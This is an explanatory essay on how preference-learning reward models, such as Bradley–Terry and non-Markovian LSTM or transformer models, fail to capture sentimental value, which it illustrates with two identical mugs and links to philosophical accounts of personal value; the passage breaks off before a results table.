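# Representing values that depend on a person's attention and history in preference learning

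## Why identical objects can differ in worth, and why reward models miss it

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person values from their choices, comparisons, ratings or statements. Developers use it to train chatbots, recommend routes and teach robots household tasks. Its usual methods score objects or outcomes by properties the machine can observe. This works badly when something matters to a person because of their history with it.

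Suppose a household robot must discard one of two white mugs to clear a shelf. The mugs are identical in shape, size, glaze and wear. One was a gift from the owner's late grandmother. The owner bought the other in a supermarket, and can tell them apart only by the hook each hangs on. If the robot asks the owner which mug to keep on ten separate days, the owner chooses the gift nine times. A standard learner predicts five times out of ten, and further training on such choices does not change the prediction.

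### How a machine learns a reward from choices

A reward function assigns each state, or each state and action, a number for how good it is. A state is the machine's description of the world at one moment. An agent with a reward function can plan by looking for the actions that bring the largest total reward over time. For some tasks, the function is easy to write down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It contrasts chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what the numbers should be.

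Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from people's behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as finding the reward function that observed, optimal behaviour maximises. Its advantage over plain imitation is that a reward function still gives guidance in situations the demonstrations never covered. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million trips. The model captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

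People do not behave optimally, so most methods allow for some random error in their choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that people's errors are often systematic rather than random. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a model that predicts the smoking well can still be wrong about what this person values.

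The reward usually rests on features, which are measured properties of a state or an object. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, work with a robot arm that carries a cup around a kitchen, and its features are the distance from the stove, the distance from a laptop and the angle of the cup. The simplest reward function is a weighted sum:

r(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x)

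Here f₁(x) to fₖ(x) are the feature values of the item x, and the weights w₁ to wₖ give how much each feature counts relative to the others. Learning a preference then means finding the weights.

When the evidence consists of comparisons between two options, the learner also needs an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that a person chooses A over B is A's share of the two strengths, p_A / (p_A + p_B). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a reward, the formula becomes

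P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so that the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Only the difference matters: as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The formula owes part of its popularity to its plainness. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proposes a measure of simplicity for models of paired comparison and shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry scores highest on it.

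Chatbot developers use the same formula. Lambert describes the usual setup, where a language model with a small added layer turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. Training adjusts the parameters to make the human judges' choices as probable as possible, which pushes the score of each chosen answer above that of the rejected one.

### The two mugs in the formula

The gift mug g and its twin t have the same shape, size, glaze and wear, so every feature takes the same value for both. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so r(g) = r(t) whatever the weights are. The predicted probability that the owner keeps the gift is therefore 1 / (1 + e⁰), which is one half. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network doesn't change this, because identical inputs produce identical outputs.

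The owner's actual rate of nine in ten corresponds to log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2, so the model's rewards for the two mugs should differ by that amount. Instead they are equal. A thousand such choices would not change the weights, because each comparison shifts every weight in proportion to the difference between the two items on that feature, and here all the differences are zero. The usual measure of error, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the owner's choice, stays at 0.69, whereas a model with the right gap would reach 0.33. The robot has no basis for choosing between the mugs, and if it breaks the tie at random, it throws away the grandmother's gift half the time.

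The error also affects other objects. Suppose the shelf holds a blue mug that the owner ranks between the two white ones, and let the Bradley–Terry strengths be 9 for the gift, 3 for the blue mug and 1 for the twin. The owner then keeps the gift over the blue mug 75% of the time, and the twin over the blue mug 25% of the time. The robot's data describe both white mugs identically. If the two comparisons are equally common, the data show a white mug chosen over the blue one 50% of the time, and the fitted model gives all three mugs the same reward. It undervalues the gift, overvalues the twin, and misses an ordinary preference about the blue mug.

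*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects a person's feedback but is not an input to the model. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry learner averages over this missing information. If every pair of options comes up equally often, the learner ranks each option by its average probability of beating the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Similarly, in Rawat and Rust's account of choice over time, a fully deliberate policy can look random to an observer who lacks part of the state. An owner who always kept the gift over the blue mug, and always kept the blue mug over the twin, would look indifferent in the robot's records. A learner that allows for random error can fit such data, but only by treating the owner's reason as noise.

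Giving each mug its own label would let the model value the two differently, but would not help it value other objects. The original Bradley–Terry model in effect uses such labels, since it assigns a strength to each item directly, and it would recover the ratio of 9 to 1 from the owner's choices. The problem arises in a later version by A. Springall, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model*, where the logarithm of an item's strength is a weighted sum of its features. Designers want to use features because they let the learner judge items it has never met. A label for one mug tells the learner nothing about the grandmother's letters, or the scarf that a friend will give the owner next winter. The label may also end up on the wrong object. If the robot identifies each mug by its hook and a guest hangs the mugs the wrong way round after washing up, the robot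 will keep the supermarket mug.

So the learner needs some representation of why the gift matters, which more measurements of the mug won't provide. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about evaluative concepts in general in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Whether a research paper is novel depends on what the field already knew, so the same text can be novel one year and stale the next. The mug's worth also depends on something outside the mug, though here it is a single person.

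### Attention, stance and history

Several different facts about the owner could lie behind the nine choices in ten, and it is easy to run them together.

One factor is present attention, meaning what the person notices now. On the tenth day the owner is late for a train, sees just two white mugs, and tells the robot to keep whichever is nearer. An hour earlier or later, with a moment to look at the hooks, the same owner would have kept the gift. The mug, its past and the owner's regard for it have not changed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a measurement of how closely looking and choosing can go together, from an experiment by Tavares and colleagues. In the experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, while a device tracked their eyes. With the true difference between the bars held fixed, each extra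 second looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing it to about 71%. Judging bars differs from choosing between keepsakes, and people may look longer at what they are already about to choose, as Xing acknowledges. The figure therefore shows an association but does not establish how much of it attention causes.

Another is stance, a person's lasting attitude toward a thing. If the owner treats the gift as a keepsake, they keep it where nobody will knock it over, a chip in the rim is a real loss even if the mug still holds tea, and a better mug would not replace it. If the owner treats it as a tool, they drink from it every morning and replace it without much regret when the handle cracks. The grandmother's gift is part of the mug's history in both cases. Unlike a state of attention, a stance persists through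 weeks when the owner does not think about mugs at all.

Worth can also depend on history, meaning what has happened between the person and the thing. The grandmother gave the owner this mug and never touched the other. The familiar case is sentimental value, which an object has for someone because of its links to people, events or experiences they care about. But history can also affect the worth of actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the desire to keep a promise. Visiting a friend on Saturday is worth more if someone promised on Monday to do it, and a reward that depends only on the present state cannot express this unless the state already includes the promise. Rewards that depend on earlier events in this way are called history-dependent, or non-Markovian.

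An object's history, a person's stance toward it, and their attention to it don't always occur together. After the careless guest swaps the mugs, the owner looks fondly at the supermarket mug and guards it as a keepsake, though the mug with the history is on the other hook. A person's stance can also change while the object's history stays the same, as when someone learns at forty that the mug they have been drinking from since college belonged to their grandmother, and within an afternoon moves it to the top shelf. More often the three occur together, since a shared past gives a person a reason to treat something as a keepsake, and people tend to notice their keepsakes. That makes it hard to tell from choices alone which of them explains a choice.

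Differences in taste are a separate problem. If one person likes heavy blue mugs and a housemate likes thin white ones, both rank mugs by their features and differ only in the weights they give those features. Such differences still cause difficulties for preference learning. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admission and learns from their ratings. Most of the users come from richer families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to offer less of it to everyone, including the students who need it. The missing variable is the user's income, and a learner that received it as an input, or fitted separate weights for each user, could tell the two groups apart.

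Giving each person separate weights does not solve the problem of the mugs. A model fitted to this owner alone would still predict a probability of 50%, however much data it had, because the owner's weights cancel just as everyone else's did. A neighbour with exactly the same taste in crockery would not mind which mug the robot threw out.

### Four views and three questions

Researchers and philosophers have given four broad answers to how a learner should represent this dependence.

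1. The person's history is a missing part of the state, and a learner can add it as a variable that carries forward whatever in the past affects present reward, as Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) do in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*.
2. The person has a stable value underneath, and limited attention distorts the choices and reports from which the learner has to recover it, which is how Xing models human comparisons.
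3. The underlying preference stays the same while the context changes how much each feature counts, as when distance from the stove matters to Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' robot only once the stove is hot.
4. What a person makes a practice of attending to is itself part of what they value, so a learner that corrects for attention may remove some of the value along with the error.

These views disagree on three questions. The first is whether any data could show how much of a choice comes from the value of the thing and how much from the person's attention or history. The second is whether the dependence on attention and history is part of the value or a mistake about it. The owner who keeps the gift is either responding to something real or making a mistake, like the smoker in Evans and colleagues' example. The third is what a learner should aim at when its own actions can change what the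 person values. If a robot puts the mug at the back of a cupboard for a year, the owner may no longer mind losing it.

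## What makes a thing matter to one person in particular

Before a learner can represent the extra worth of the grandmother's mug, its designers need some idea of what that worth consists in. Philosophers have approached this in two ways. Some ask how a thing can be worth keeping for its own sake when only its past sets it apart. Others ask why friends, families and homes should give one person stronger reasons than they give everybody else.

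### Worth that depends on something outside the thing

The philosopher G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature, so exact duplicates have the same intrinsic value. A reward function defined on an object's features likewise assigns the two mugs equal value. Moore recognised only one other kind of value, value as a means to something else. On his view, any extra value the gift has over its twin would have to be a kind of usefulness, perhaps as a source of pleasant memories.

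In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1996; first published 1983) argued that people confuse two distinctions. The first is about where a thing's goodness comes from, either the thing itself (intrinsic) or something outside it (extrinsic). The second is about how people value the thing, either for its own sake (final) or as a means (instrumental). The two distinctions need not match, so a thing could be good for its own sake even though its goodness comes from something outside it. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. Nobody would think about coats if human beings did not feel the cold, but people who want a mink coat will not accept a plastic parka instead, even a warmer one.

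Anthony Hatzimoysis, who wrote one of the few earlier articles on sentimental value, worried that the example of a coat, which is still useful, ties final value to usefulness and so leaves out keepsakes like broken ivory combs and pebbles from the beach. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, replied that usefulness was only one possible basis for a thing's final value, which could equally depend on its rarity, its place in history, or its having belonged to a particular person.

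In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) accept Korsgaard's conclusion but not her argument for it, which places the source of a thing's value outside it, in people's desires for it. They point out that what gives a thing its value can differ from the properties for which people value it. Chess has legal moves only because of human conventions, but whether a given move is legal depends on the position on the board. Similarly, an owner's desires might give mugs their value, but if the owner desires them for their shape and glaze, an identical mug will have the same value. This is why fitting separate weights to the owner left the two mugs tied. For the gift to be worth more than its twin, the owner has to value it for its relation to something or someone else.

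Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's examples involve such relations: a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, Napoleon's hat, a gun from the battle of Verdun. A sceptic can reply that the dress is just a means of feeling connected to Diana. They answer that a wish for connection may have caused someone to treasure the dress, but that the person need not treasure it as a means to that connection. They compare the dress to a wilderness that no person has touched, which would keep its value for people who could never go there, so its value can't lie only in the contact it offers them.

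Another way to resist the argument is to assign the final value to a state of affairs instead of the dress itself. The valuable state is the one in which Diana's dress exists, and her ownership is an internal part of it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the order of explanation, because the existence of the dress is worth something only if the dress is. They also doubt that anyone could say whether the valuable state is that the dress exists, that it goes on existing, or that nobody wilfully destroys it. The dispute matters less to a designer of reward functions, since a reward function scores states anyway. Both sides agree that a description must include Diana to capture the value.

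Two objects can matter to a person in the same way if they share the same history. Windsor, in *Keepsakes*, imagines two old prints of a photograph of one's grandfather, made at the same time and kept in the same family album ever since. Either print will do as well as the other, because they share the history that makes them worth keeping. Similarly, if the grandmother had given the owner both white mugs on the same birthday, and the owner had used them alike, the robot could discard either one and keep the other. Labeling each mug separately would not capture that their shared history makes them interchangeable.

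### Sentimental value

In *Sentimental Value*, Fletcher (2009) defines an object as having sentimental value if it is valuable for its own sake because of one or more links to a relationship or an experience. A person or animal may have owned, given, received or used the object within a relationship of family, friendship or romantic love, or a person may have used or acquired it during a significant experience.

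Fletcher admits that the definition doesn't explain why such links create value in some cases and not in others. One of his examples is a man who grows attached to a book because a good friend owns it, though the friend read it with complete indifference and the two never discussed it. The link exists, but the attachment seems misplaced. A robot that logged every gift and gave each one extra reward would overvalue many gifts the person never wanted.

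Fletcher thinks a link creates value partly through feeling. Some affection has to be there at the start, so an object does not become sentimentally valuable merely because one's employer once used it. But the value can outlast the affection. Two people who have separated and now feel little for each other may still have things from their years together that are worth keeping. However, Gaïa Vu Ngoc argues in *On Sentimental Value*, on the Blog of the APA, that a former neighbourhood or daily routine can become precious only in retrospect, though it stirred no particular emotion at the time. If that is right, a learner could not tell from a person's feelings on the day of an event whether its souvenirs will come to matter to them.

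Fletcher argues that keepsakes matter for more than the comfort they produce. If the mug were only a source of comfort, the owner should gladly swap it for anything that gave slightly more, and should have nothing to regret. But people refuse such swaps. They may accept a large enough offer, but even then they can reasonably regret the loss, which suggests that they gave up something the new good did not replace. People also cherish reminders of the dead that make them sadder on balance. A keepsake's value can still be finite, and a reward gap such as the 2.2 that fits the owner's nine choices in ten is consistent with all of these observations.

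Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, agrees that keepsakes are more than means but denies that they have final value. The paper discusses the stock examples of Diana's dress, Korsgaard's coat, and the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which Shelly Kagan had offered as something valuable for its own sake. Tucker considers three accounts of final value: value that derives from nothing else, value that makes a thing fit to care about for its own sake, and a direct contribution to the value of the world. The examples fail to meet any of the three, for much the same reason. The pen has its supposed final value because it was an instrument of emancipation, and it has value as an instrument because emancipation was good. "Because" is transitive, so the pen's value derives from the value of something else. The dress's value is also derivative, since the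 dress would lose it if Diana had been a villain.

Tucker thinks all three are really cases of sentimental value, which he takes to be, roughly, a thing's capacity to stir someone's feelings. Final value is impartial, but people differ in what moves them, so a thing has sentimental value only for a particular person. Lincoln's pen seems valuable for everyone because so many people have strong feelings about Lincoln.

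*Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophy et cetera, replies well to the first of Tucker's two claims. It argues that whether a value is final depends on what kind of care is fitting, not on why that care is fitting. Someone who wants an x-ray to show an unbroken bone cares about the image only as a sign, and any equally informative image would do. Lincoln's pen is not replaceable in this way, even though its importance derives from emancipation. The post does not address Tucker's other claim, that such value is relative to a person, which is hard to deny in the case of the mug.

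The disagreement between Tucker and Fletcher would affect what a learner records. If sentimental value is the power to stir feelings, as Tucker holds, the learner should track how the owner responds to the mug. Under Fletcher's definition, it should track the mug's past. If a wedding ring no longer moves either of the people who exchanged it, it has lost its sentimental value on Tucker's view but could still have some on Fletcher's.

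### Who has reason to care

Matthes (2015), in *Impersonal Value, Universal Value, and the Scope of Cultural Heritage*, makes the idea that some value is personal more precise. A thing has impersonal value if everyone has a reason to value it, though perhaps not a compelling one, as with Niagara Falls. Matthes's grandfather's ring lacks impersonal value because the fact that it was his grandfather's gives a stranger no reason to treasure it. Everyone still has reason to respect the ring, for instance by not destroying it. Similarly, a guest in the owner's kitchen need not be fond of the mug but should be careful when washing it.

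A group can share personal value in this sense. Matthes describes a softball team whose members pass the site of a demolished bar and still call it theirs. Personal value also doesn't require a blood tie. Matthes would have the same reason to value his grandfather's ring if he had been adopted, or had been the man's close friend, because his reason is that the man was a valued part of his life. A family tree would therefore be a poor way to predict whose keepsakes matter to whom.

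*Why The Rose Matters* (2025) argues against Gwen Bradford's suggestion that personal and impersonal kinds of irreplaceable value may differ only in amount. Its example is the rose in *The Little Prince*, which gives only the prince reasons to cherish it, whereas a Stradivarius violin gives everyone reasons to cherish it. The paper treats the rose as good *for* the prince because he has the sort of attachment to it that gives a person security. A learner that followed this view would have to score pairs of a person and a thing, because no single score for the rose would be right for everybody.

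### Caring more about one of two equally good things

Lovett and Riedener (2025), in *Touching the Good*, ask which relationships give a thing personal significance, the extra weight it properly has for one person because of their relationship to it. If bulldozers threaten a woman's childhood home along with many equally good houses, it seems right for her to care more about her own home. If a mathematician's proof fails after three years of work, and colleagues' proofs fail too, it seems right for him to care more about his own. It does not seem right to care especially about strangers because they share one's skin colour or have the same number of hairs. An account of personal significance should explain the difference.

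The simplest account is subjectivist, a view some readers find in Bernard Williams. It holds that a thing is significant to people because of their own desires, commitments and concerns. This fits attachments that people choose. Someone may have no tie to a football team before starting to support it, and it then seems fine to care more about this team than about its rivals. But if caring is all that counts, a man who has known his neighbour for decades and feels nothing for her has no special reason to help her, and someone who prefers people of their own skin colour has a special reason to favour them. Lovett and Riedener reject both results. A subjectivist might accept them, and Vu Ngoc's example of Jeanne gives some support for the subjectivist view of keepsakes. Jeanne treasures mementos of people who did not deserve her love, and it would be odd to tell her that the mementos have no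 sentimental value. It is much harder to accept that a preference for one's own skin colour gives someone a reason for favouritism.

Samuel Scheffler avoids this problem by arguing that a thing is significant to someone who has a relationship to it that is valuable in its own right. A long friendship is valuable in this way, unlike having the same number of hairs as someone, regardless of how anyone feels. The main objection is that this account puts the value in the relationship rather than mainly in the person. Lovett and Riedener describe a neighbour, Lynn, who has to run a household and a business alone after a car accident leaves her partner Rachel bedridden. Someone who treats Lynn as a stranger mainly fails to value Lynn, and only secondarily fails to value a friendship. A defender of Scheffler could borrow the reply to Tucker and say that the friendship explains why special concern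 is fitting, but the concern is for Lynn. This answers much of the objection but doesn't explain why some relationships are valuable and others aren't.

Simon Keller's individualist account locates the value in Lynn herself, who is significant to her neighbour because of her own qualities, such as her kindness. But many other people are as kind as Lynn, and Keller has to explain why the neighbour should not care equally about them. The twin mugs are an extreme case. He responds with a form of particularism, which means roughly that no general principle has to explain why this individual's qualities count for someone and another's do not. Critics have complained that this explains nothing. It would also be of little use to a learner, which has to generalize from the mug to the scarf.

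Lovett and Riedener find an acquaintance account in Kieran Setiya's work, on which people should care especially about things whose value they know at first hand, as the woman knows her childhood home. The failed proof is a counterexample. Suppose a colleague has told the mathematician about every dead end and small success in another failed proof, so that the mathematician now understands it better than his own, parts of which he has forgotten. His own failed proof still matters more to him, and appropriately so, because he made it. The acquaintance account considers only how the world has affected a person, so it leaves out the person's own effects on the world.

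Niko Kolodny's resonance account holds that people should respond to a shared history in a way that resembles the response its parts called for, adjusted to the importance of the whole. If many meetings with Lynn each called for sympathy, the history as a whole calls for a lasting and open-ended sympathy. If two neighbours campaigned together against a power plant, each has reason to step in for the other out of solidarity. Lovett and Riedener object that resonance is only a form that several principles share, as Kolodny himself says, and that the principles themselves explain the cases. Other things being equal, they would prefer a single explanation for all of them. An engineer might accept a list of principles if each gave the right answers.

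### Contact with a thing's value

Lovett and Riedener's own explanation is that the woman is in contact with the value of the home, and the mathematician with the value of the proof. They start from value facts, which make certain feelings and actions appropriate. The beauty of the Grand Canyon, for example, makes awe appropriate and gives people reason to protect it. A value fact is significant to a person to the extent that it is manifest in their current life, or that their current life is manifest in it.

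"Manifestation" here means a causal link that is not accidental. Suppose Rachel's accident led two passers-by who gave her first aid to fall in love and have a child who became a great painter. Rachel would have helped to cause the beauty of the paintings, but the link would be accidental, and she would have no special reason to admire them. Lovett and Riedener explain manifestation through dispositions. A fragile vase is disposed to shatter when someone drops it, and if it shatters for that reason, the shattering manifests its fragility. If the person who dropped it then has to pay for it and falls into debt, the fragility has helped to cause the debt. But the debt does not manifest the fragility, because fragility is a disposition to shatter, not to put people in debt.

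Some values are not dispositions, so the definition needs another step. A painting's beauty may be distinct from its tendency to delight people, but it explains that tendency non-causally, as being crimson explains being red. Philosophers call this relation grounding. Lovett and Riedener count two facts as connected if either grounds the other. On their definition, q manifests p if q, or something connected to q, comes about through the exercise of a disposition that is p or is connected to p. A visitor's delight in the painting therefore manifests its beauty.

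The childhood home was disposed to make people feel at home and to leave them with fond memories. The woman's love for the place manifests those dispositions, and so the home's value is manifest in her life. With the proof, the connection runs the other way, from the person to the thing. Apart from the one bad lemma, the proof was excellent, and its excellence manifests the mathematician's intelligence and patience, while the colleague's proof manifests the colleague's. Having as many hairs as a stranger creates neither connection, because it doesn't bring the stranger's good qualities into one's life or one's own into the stranger's. Contact also varies in degree with how central the connected facts are to the life and to the value. For example, a person's love for their children is more central to their life than a dislike of toads.

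The contact account also covers the football supporter, because admiring a team is one way for its skill to be manifest in the supporter's life. This makes the result about skin colour less secure. Someone who notices and admires good qualities only in people of their own colour is in contact with those qualities, and so has extra reason to care about those people. The shared colour is still not the reason, but the account does not explain what was wrong with the selective admiration. Lovett and Riedener know of no deeper explanation for why contact matters and are content to treat it as a basic fact about reasons. They rest their case on how much it explains, including gratitude to benefactors and the duty to compensate people one has wronged.

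### The two mugs again

The contact account needs to be supplemented to give the expected answer about the mugs. On this account, contact strengthens the reasons that a thing's value already provides. For example, if each mug has a value of 1 for drinking tea, and the owner's equal use of both doubles the weight of each, both score 2. An owner who saved the gift for special occasions and drank from the supermarket mug every morning would even be in closer contact with the supermarket mug's usefulness.

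The account can favour the gift only if the gift has a value that its twin lacks. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's argument allows for such a value, and Fletcher's list identifies it. The gift is worth something because the grandmother gave it. Her affection disposed her to give such things, and the owner's fond memory of receiving the mug manifests that affection. None of this is true of the supermarket mug. A learner would therefore have to represent both the value that the mug has because of its past and the strength of this owner's connection to that value.

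The accounts also differ over when the mug becomes significant. Suppose a person learns at forty that the mug they have used since college was their grandmother's. A subjectivist would say that it became significant then, when the person's concerns changed. If the grandmother had passed it on out of affection, Lovett and Riedener could say that her affection was already manifest in the person's life, and that the person had a reason to take care of the mug before learning whose it had been.

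A thing can also lose its significance. Lovett and Riedener hold that the past matters only through what remains of it in a person's current life, so someone who visited Massachusetts as a small child, and has kept no memory or taste from the visit, has no special reason to care about Massachusetts. Likewise, an owner in whom nothing remained of the grandmother or her gift would have no special reason to keep the mug. Fletcher's definition does not require that anything of the past remain.

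The table shows which facts about a person settle whether a thing is significant to them on each of the six accounts.

| Account | Present desires | The relationship | Acquaintance | What the person did and made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivist | Yes | No | No | No |
| Relationship | No | Yes, if it is valuable in its own right | Only as part of the relationship | Only as part of the relationship |
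| Individualist | No | No | No | No; the thing's own qualities settle it |
| Acquaintance | No | No | Yes | No |
| Resonance | Sometimes, as aims | Yes | Yes, through past encounters | Yes, for example through shared projects |
| Contact | Yes, if they respond to the thing's value | Only through what it leaves in the person's current life | Yes, if the thing's value has affected the person | Yes, if the person's abilities or character show in the thing |

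## First view: a person's history can be added to the state

The robot could not tell the two white mugs apart because its description of them did not mention the grandmother. On the first view, designers should add the missing history to the description and change nothing else. A reward that depends on an earlier event becomes an ordinary reward once the state includes that event, and the usual methods for learning and planning apply.

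The view is always correct if the state at each moment is a complete record of everything that has happened so far, because any reward that depends on the past is then a function of the present state. But such a state never occurs twice, so a learner that treated each state separately could not apply what it learned in one state to any other. The more interesting claim is that a short summary of the past is enough, one that keeps only what still affects reward. For a promise to visit a friend on Saturday, the summary is a single yes or no. It is harder to say whether such a short summary exists for a grandmother's gift, and whether a robot could fill it in.

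### Stable tastes and accumulated capital

Economists had a version of this view decades before reward models existed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as constant over time and similar across people, and explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and what people have accumulated. Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that the listener's skill grows while the taste stays the same.

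Households in their model get no utility from goods directly. They combine goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, and utility depends on that. If M is the appreciation of music and Z is everything else, then at date j

U = U(M, Z), with Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ) and Sⱼ = F(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

where t is time spent on music, E is the effect of education, and S is a stock of "music capital", one kind of what they call consumption capital. Past listening builds up the stock, and a larger stock makes an hour of listening produce more appreciation. Practised listeners therefore pay less for each unit of appreciation and consume more of it, although U has not changed.

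For heroin the sign is reversed. The user wants euphoria, but past euphoria runs the stock down, so the same dose produces less of it later. If the user's demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that it falls only a little as each unit of euphoria takes more heroin, the user takes more heroin over the years and enjoys less euphoria. An onlooker would see a growing appetite for heroin, although the user's taste for euphoria stays constant in the model. Stigler and Becker add that users who accurately foresaw these effects would be worse off if somebody prevented them from taking the drug. This claim is hard to reconcile with the smoker who lights up every day while wishing to quit, because it counts the whole pattern of use as what the person wants.

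Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* later extended the idea to a stock of personal capital, which comes from past experience, and a stock of social capital, which comes from other people's influence. Critics thought the approach was a verbal trick. Callahan (2001), in a Mises Daily article also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, complained that it rules out changes of taste by definition, since it counts anything most people would call a change of taste as a change in consumption capital. The complaint is fair against the general claim, because someone can postulate a stock to explain any change in behaviour, and Stigler and Becker themselves say the claim does not permit direct proof. But a model that specifies a particular stock and the law it follows can still turn out to be wrong. Stigler and Becker's model predicts, for instance, that a tax will reduce consumption relatively little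 for harmful addictions and relatively much for beneficial ones, which economists can check.

In this model, the mug's owner and a stranger would have the same taste for, say, remembrance, but years with the grandmother would let the owner produce more of it from a minute with the gift. This predicts the owner's choices, but it treats the mug as an input, so anything else that produced as much remembrance would serve equally well. Fletcher denies that this is true of keepsakes. Putting history directly into the reward doesn't imply that the mug is replaceable in this way.

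### A reward function with memory

Early and colleagues start from a person who watches a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and judges how good it was overall. The usual assumption is that this overall score, the return, is a sum of rewards for the separate steps:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)

They give the reward a third argument, the hidden state h, and a rule δ that updates h at each step:

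G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The starting value h₀ is the same for every trajectory. Applying the rule twice gives h₂ = δ(δ(h₀, s₀, a₀), s₁, a₁), and in general h depends on every earlier state and action. The reward can therefore depend on the whole past, but only through h. The pair (sₜ, hₜ) is a state in the ordinary sense because once the learner has the pair and the next action, earlier states and actions don't help it predict the reward or the next pair.

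The training data are many trajectories, each labeled with a single number, its return, but not with the rewards for individual steps. The learner fits R, δ and h₀ by minimizing the squared error of its predicted returns. Early and colleagues noticed that this has the form of multiple instance learning, an established problem in which each label belongs to a whole bag of items and the learner must infer each item's contribution.

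To represent h, they use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers as its memory. Learned gates control how much of the old list is kept. They compare three LSTM designs with a baseline without memory, which scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The simplest LSTM design predicts the return from the memory at the end of the trajectory. It doesn't output step rewards, so these have to be calculated afterwards from how much each added step changes the predicted return. Another design outputs a reward at every step and sums these, so training adjusts the step rewards directly. The most complex design also passes the current step's features directly to the layers that output the reward, so the memory only needs to hold information about the past.

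Two of the test tasks have the same structure as the mugs. An agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the recorded state contains only its position. In the Key task, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key from another zone. In the Charger task, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to 1, and each step in the treasure zone gives a reward equal to the current charge. Ignoring travel time, an agent that charges for c steps receives a total reward of 0.02c × (100 − c), which is highest at c = 50.

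The treasure zone looks the same with and without the key, so a model without memory can at best give it an average reward. On Key, that model's mean squared error in predicting returns was 7.76, while the three LSTM designs had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. Predicting returns accurately did not guarantee that a model assigned reward to the right steps. The simplest LSTM design predicted returns best, but its error on the step rewards was 0.010, hardly better than the 0.011 of the model without memory. The most elaborate design reduced this error to 0.001. On Charger, that design correctly learned a higher reward for the treasure zone as the charge rose, and the charge could be read from its memory.

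Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards. The agents with the most elaborate design came closest to the performance of agents that had both the true reward and the true hidden state. Agents that received the true reward but could observe only their position did badly. So a household robot would need the history both to score outcomes and to choose actions.

All of these labels came from programmed scoring rules, though the method does tolerate errors in them. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the most elaborate design did as badly as the memoryless design did with perfect labels. The designers kept h to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough, but nobody knows in advance how many numbers are needed to summarise a person's life.

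Early and colleagues allow h to be either a fact about the world that the person can detect and the record omits, or a fact about the person's psychology, and they point out that the mathematics is the same. Their examples include an owner's mood, which changes the owner's ratings of a personal assistant, and the tendency to judge an experience by its peak and its end. They leave open whether an agent should serve such biases or correct for them. They also require that the hidden state only "spectates", meaning that events can affect it but it can never affect events. Keepsakes can break this condition, as when an owner moves the gift to the top shelf because of the grandmother. The model would have to let the hidden state affect what the owner does, and it could then use where people put their things as evidence of what the things mean to them.

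### Memory within a short clip

People find it easier to compare two clips of behaviour than to put a number on one. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, adapted the idea to comparisons and tested it on human judgements. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but replace the reward of each option with a weighted sum over the H steps of a clip:

V = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

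The reward rₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t. The importance weight wₜ depends on the whole clip, including later steps, since a later event can make an earlier one decisive. If each reward depends only on the present step and every weight is 1, the model reduces to the standard one. A transformer, the kind of network used in current language models, produces both the rewards and the weights. One part processes the clip from the beginning and outputs the rewards, and another compares all the steps with each other and outputs the weights.

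The researchers served as the human judges and compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task. The table gives average scores for agents trained on three kinds of learned reward and for agents trained on the benchmark's own reward.

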